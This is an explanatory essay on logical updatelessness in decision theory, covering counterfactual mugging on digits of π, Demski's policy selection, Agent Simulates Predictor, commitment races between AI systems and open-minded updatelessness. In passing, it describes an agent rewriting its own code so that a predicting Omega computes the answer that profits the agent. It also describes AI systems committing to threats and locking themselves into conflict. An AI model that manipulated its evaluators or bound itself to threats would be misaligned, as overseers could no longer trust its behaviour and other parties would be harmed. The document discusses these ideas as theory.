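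This is easy when the test occupies one line. In a program that mixes the calculation with everything else, it may be hard to find the right place to edit. One commenter on Nesov's post asks whether you should also pay if Omega uses the parity of 0. The commenter argues that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, and that Omega's answer would depend on how someone happened to write its code. An agent that knew this code would rewrite itself to make Omega compute the profitable answer. If problems like this count as fair, the commenter concludes, no decision procedure is reflectively consistent. Nesov thinks parity differs from a remote digit of π only in degree, since the parity of 1 affects more of an agent's reasoning and is therefore harder to change.

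Omega could avoid editing anything by running your program to see what you would do if someone told you that the digit was even. But a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that this fails if you check the digit yourself, because you would find that it is odd.

Dai suggests another way to justify paying. If Omega makes its prediction by editing your code, then when you find that the digit is even, you can't tell whether it really is even or you are the edited copy. You should therefore act as though you don't know the digit. This argument doesn't require you to think that a logical truth could have been otherwise, but it works only if Omega uses this method and you know it does.

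### The search for a state of ignorance

An agent that wants to pay needs a belief state from before it knew the digit, and there are many of these. It could go back to the moment before it computed this digit, or before it knew how to compute π. If it went back far enough, it would not know whether 0 is even, and it would have to take Omega's offer about that too.

One candidate is a "universal inductor", which learns from data without being given axioms and favours patterns with short descriptions. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why it isn't ignorant enough. A short program prints all the digits of π, while a sequence that matches π for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe. A powerful universal inductor therefore assigns high probability to the correct late digits of π, even if it has been given no mathematics.

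*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries scoring inconsistent theories by how close they come to being consistent. A theory's "quality" is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen requirement of consistency, and a statement gets the score of the best theory that contains it. A false claim about a distant digit could score highly, since a theory containing it might violate few requirements. But the score doesn't determine what the agent would do if the digit were different, which Omega still needs to know.

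### A weak agent directing a stronger one

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant attributes the difficulty to the agent getting smarter over time. In the usual models of updateless choice, the agent knows every logical truth from the start and only makes observations. Since it never gets smarter, it can work out its whole policy at the beginning, and its later selves can follow that policy without thinking.

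A real agent also learns logic over time. Its early self can't hold a table that assigns an action to everything it might later prove. The early self has to choose a program for its later self to run, and that program will reason in ways the early self can't follow. Garrabrant compares the early self to a person who designs an AI more powerful than they are and wants it to keep following their wishes.

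An agent's early and late selves must share one standard if they are never to conflict. The standard must be simple enough for the early self to apply, and the late self must still serve it, using everything it has learned since. Garrabrant calls an agent without such conflicts reflectively stable, and says that updatelessness is basically the only known way to build one. Extending this approach to agents that learn logical facts is the problem of logical updatelessness, which he considers one of the central open problems in decision theory.

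### Letting an early state choose

Demski proposes a partial solution in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses a logical inductor, the market that sets probabilities for unproved sentences, at two stages of its development:

1. Run the market for a short time, f(n).
2. Use its prices to estimate the expected utility of each program on a list. Each program takes the market's later prices as input and returns an action.
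3. Choose the program with the highest estimate.
4. Run the market for the full time, n, give the new prices to the chosen program, and do what it returns.

For example, if f(n) were the square root of n, an agent with a million steps to think would use the program it had chosen after a thousand steps.

One program on the list takes whichever action looks best by the later prices, so an agent that chooses it behaves like an updating agent. Another program pays Omega regardless of what the later prices imply about the digit. If the digit is too hard for the early market to compute, "odd" and "even" both trade at around 50 cents, and the second program looks better. The agent then pays, although it knows by the time it acts that the digit is even.

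Programs can only join the list slowly. If too many arrived at once, most estimates would be poor, and the highest-rated program would probably be one the market had overrated. With slow growth, a trader can notice the overrating and profit by betting against the leading programs, which corrects their prices.

The method also handles several older problems. It explores occasionally, so it learns to take a $10 bill rather than a $5 bill. It refuses to pay the XOR blackmailer, because the early market assigns the same chance of disaster to both policies. But Demski is fairly sure that it fails on Troll Bridge. A small enough f(n) delays the argument against crossing, but f(n) has to keep growing, so the early state eventually includes the argument and the agent stops crossing.

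### Too early and too late

Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick", because it works only if one chooses f well, and he has no principle for choosing it. Slower growth in f lets the agent pay Omega for easier digits, but it also makes the agent rely on a cruder market for its decision. To treat an easy digit as open, the agent must also take other crazy possibilities seriously.

The agent loses more by waiting in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's whole calculation and learn what is in box B before it chooses. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't reproduce all of this reasoning, but she can foresee its conclusion, so she leaves box B empty. The agent gets only $1,000 because it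 was able to work out what she had done.

Policy selection avoids this if the early state chooses before it can tell what the predictor did. Suppose, with invented figures, that she thinks for 1,000 steps and the agent for a million:

| When the agent chooses its policy | What it knows by then | Policy it chooses | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After 10 steps** | Almost nothing | Could be either | Depends on luck |
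| **After 100 steps** | How she predicts, but not her prediction | One box | $1,000,000 |
| **After 10,000 steps** | Her prediction | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the second row, the predictor has time to repeat the agent's early calculation and see which policy it chose, so she fills the box. The agent can still simulate her later, because its policy ignores the result.

The best policy also depends on the predictor's rule for filling the box. If she fills it whenever she gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent should take one box just over 95% of the time, which adds almost $50 to its average payoff. If she instead fills it in proportion to her confidence, the agent should always take one box, because each percentage point of two-boxing gains it $10 and costs it about $10,000.

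Demski adds a case in which the agent's existence depends on its policy. Someone will run the agent's program only if they can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent would prefer not to plant, but it would rather plant than never exist. If it infers that it exists before choosing a policy, it has no reason to plant, so nobody runs it. It must therefore choose while it is still uncertain whether it exists, which is impossible if its starting information includes facts about itself.

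One reader suggested letting an even earlier state decide how to use the early one. That can help in particular cases, but it leaves the first choice to a state that knows even less. Another reader thought human intuition should determine what an agent is updateless about, because mistakes in either direction could be serious. An AI that ignored too much evidence might hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one that ignored too little might miss chances to cooperate.

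Demski also concludes that what depends on an agent's choice varies with the computing power used to assess it, and that nothing marks any one amount as the correct one to use. From an early state, the prediction depends on the agent's policy, but from a late state it is a known fact. If Demski is right, an agent can't use a theory of logical counterfactuals to decide when to choose, because the theory's answer depends on when the agent applies it.

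### A game that rewards the worse predictor

In Slepnev's number game, both players have a stake in the outcome, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has nothing to gain from the agent's mistakes. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10 without communicating. If the sum is at most 10, each gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Suppose one player can predict the other perfectly. The other can't predict at all, but knows what she is up against and expects the predictor to make the best of whatever she writes:

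| She writes | Predictor's best reply | She gets | Predictor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| **9** | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| **10** | Any number | $10 or nothing | $0 |

She writes 9. Writing 10 would be risky, because the predictor would get nothing whatever it wrote and so would have no reason to choose 0. The predictor foresees the 9, writes 1, and gets $1. Two players who couldn't predict each other might well have settled on 5 each.

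The predictor could adopt a policy of writing 5 no matter what it foresees. If the other player knew about this policy, her best reply would also be 5. But she can't examine the predictor, and if she writes 9 expecting it to give way, they both get nothing. They also get nothing if each player tries to profit from the other's foresight by writing 9.

FairBots can prove that they will both cooperate, but a proof that they will agree doesn't determine how to divide $10. Demski expects games between agents that use policy selection to have very different outcomes if the agents fix their policies after different amounts of thinking.

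### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry enough about their reputation.

When two such agents meet, the first to commit can have a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees her do it and can still steer. If both throw their wheels out at once, they crash.

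An agent commits first, regardless of clock time, if it fixes its policy before it has learned about the other's, and it can learn just by thinking about what the other will do. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Agents therefore have an incentive to do it early, before they have thought much about game theory. Dai's 2023 assessment, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists these races among the unsolved problems and adds that it isn't clear how to make logical updatelessness work.

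Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They differ slightly on what counts as bullying, because they use different definitions of a fair bargain, and when they meet years later they are locked into a war. Suppose, for instance, that they are dividing $10 and the second can make use of at most $5:

| Definition of a fair split | First party | Second party |
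|---|---|---|
| **Nash:** maximise the product of the gains | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** share in proportion to the most each could get | $6.67 | $3.33 |

If the first party insists on the lower row and the second on the upper row, their demands add up to $11.67. Each thinks it is asking only for what it is owed, and neither can back down.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents, even if they foresee this problem, would balance the value of thinking longer against the value of committing early, and that the second motive leads them to commit sooner than is good for them as a group. Threats and costly fights are rare among people today, but he doesn't find this reassuring, because a program can bind itself by altering its code in a way few people can match, and because people do fight when no authority restrains them. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one. But he recalls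 that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to commit himself.

A commitment can do less damage if it is probabilistic. Suppose the second party thinks $5 each is fair and faces a firm demand for $6.67. It could accept the remaining $3.33 with a probability of just under 75%. The first party then expects slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than an equal split. If it makes the demand anyway, they still reach a deal about three times in four. But this policy deters only a party that learns about it before committing, and the race to commit discourages parties from learning about each other's policies first.

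*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent can resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other party until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster. The weaker player in the number game also refuses to look, and if both players do this, they can both write 9.

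### Revising a policy when new possibilities come to mind

An agent that commits early may not have thought of the possibility that matters most. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin suggest a way for an updateless agent to revise its policy in such cases without updating in the ordinary sense.

They use a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first. Alice sees whether he dares or swerves, and then makes her own move. Her payoff is 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor foresees her policy and does what is best for himself, so if she always dares, he swerves. But there may also be a "crazy" predictor who dares no matter what. If her prior probability of meeting him is p, her two main policies are worth:

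- always dare: −10p
- swerve if he dares: −1

She should always dare if p is below 10%.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare, but her opponent dares first, and she thinks of them only then. A closed-minded agent would ignore the new idea and keep to the plan. An open-minded agent would ask what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of both types of predictor, and follow the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides she should have given each type a probability of 50%, daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

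She still doesn't treat his move as evidence. If she decides that the right prior probability that the predictor was crazy was 5%, daring is worth −0.5 and she dares, even though a normal predictor who expected this would have swerved. An agent that updated on his move would conclude that he was crazy, and would swerve.

A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. He dares because he expects this to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, and she gets −1 when she could have had 0. A variant of the theory has her keep to the old plan whenever revising it would expose her to this kind of manipulation, but she then drives into any crazy predictor she meets. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can both always be best by the revised prior and be immune to exploitation, and they prefer the version that can be exploited.

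They leave open how an agent should choose its new prior and how to extend the theory to logical uncertainty. They also note that other agents might be able to simulate a fixed policy more easily, which would make it a more effective commitment. An open-minded agent might then want to become closed-minded, and the race would start again.

Demski begins *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) with a different complaint against ordinary updateless agents. An agent that pays Omega once will pay again if Omega returns a week later with the same request about the same coin toss, just as Ana paid every day over a lake she knew was fresh.

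Under the rule that Macé and colleagues propose, the agent would still pay if it had considered both sides of the coin and repeated offers from the start, because nothing new would have occurred to it. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, describes the aim more broadly, as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Deciding which changes to allow is the same kind of problem as choosing f.

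### Soto's argument

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that updateless agents face an unavoidable trade-off. For any piece of information, an agent must decide whether to let its later actions depend on it. Doing so lets the agent respond well to what it learns, but others can predict and exploit its responses. An agent that ignores the information can't be exploited this way, but it may act on a foolish guess.

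An agent that learns everything first and decides afterwards which facts to use can be exploited by others if that decision depends on what it has learned. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, it amounts to a commitment made in advance.

Yudkowsky objects that a rational agent never has a reason to avoid information, because an updateless agent learns by responding to each fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but it doesn't resolve the problem. The agent that simulates its predictor isn't harmed by the simulation if its policy ignores the result, but some earlier state had to choose that policy, and how well it chose depends on what it knew. Soto argues that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs determines when its actions should depend on a fact. Agents with different priors will therefore choose different policies, and these may clash.

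Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would make coordination easy. A cleverer player gets better at a fixed task, such as beating a human at Go, but not at beating a copy of itself. Likewise, cleverer bargainers can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get more than their share. Nobody has shown which of these improves faster, so the analogy supports caution more than pessimism about coordination.

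A defender of open-mindedness replies that the theory can account for Soto's concern. If an agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded would be harmful, and gives them enough weight, then under the theory the agent can be right to stop. If it knows of no such reasons, assuming that some exist would be arbitrary. This rule is sensible for one agent, but it doesn't ensure that two agents with different reasons will adopt compatible policies.

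Another commenter would update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, which would keep commitment races within reasonable limits, and it can still cooperate in many realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. Soto replies that the distinction isn't sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that one can cleanly separate truths of logic from truths of experience. The commenter thinks it is clear enough for a program with a defined input channel. This seems right except when the program learns a logical fact through that channel, for example by reading a digit of π off an external calculator. Soto also replies that some agents may keep exploiting logical facts whatever the rest do. The commenter asks for an example from bargaining in which logical updatelessness would help, and suspects that it mostly leads to terrible decisions.

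The commenter's rule also costs money in the problems above. An agent that follows it refuses to pay Omega once it has computed the digit. If the agent can simulate Newcomb's predictor, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The commenter accepts these losses because they are probably rare, and suggests that an agent that foresees one could commit itself in advance, for instance by building another agent. Soto replies that the agent would have to choose this commitment before it had thought much about anything, so it might choose badly.
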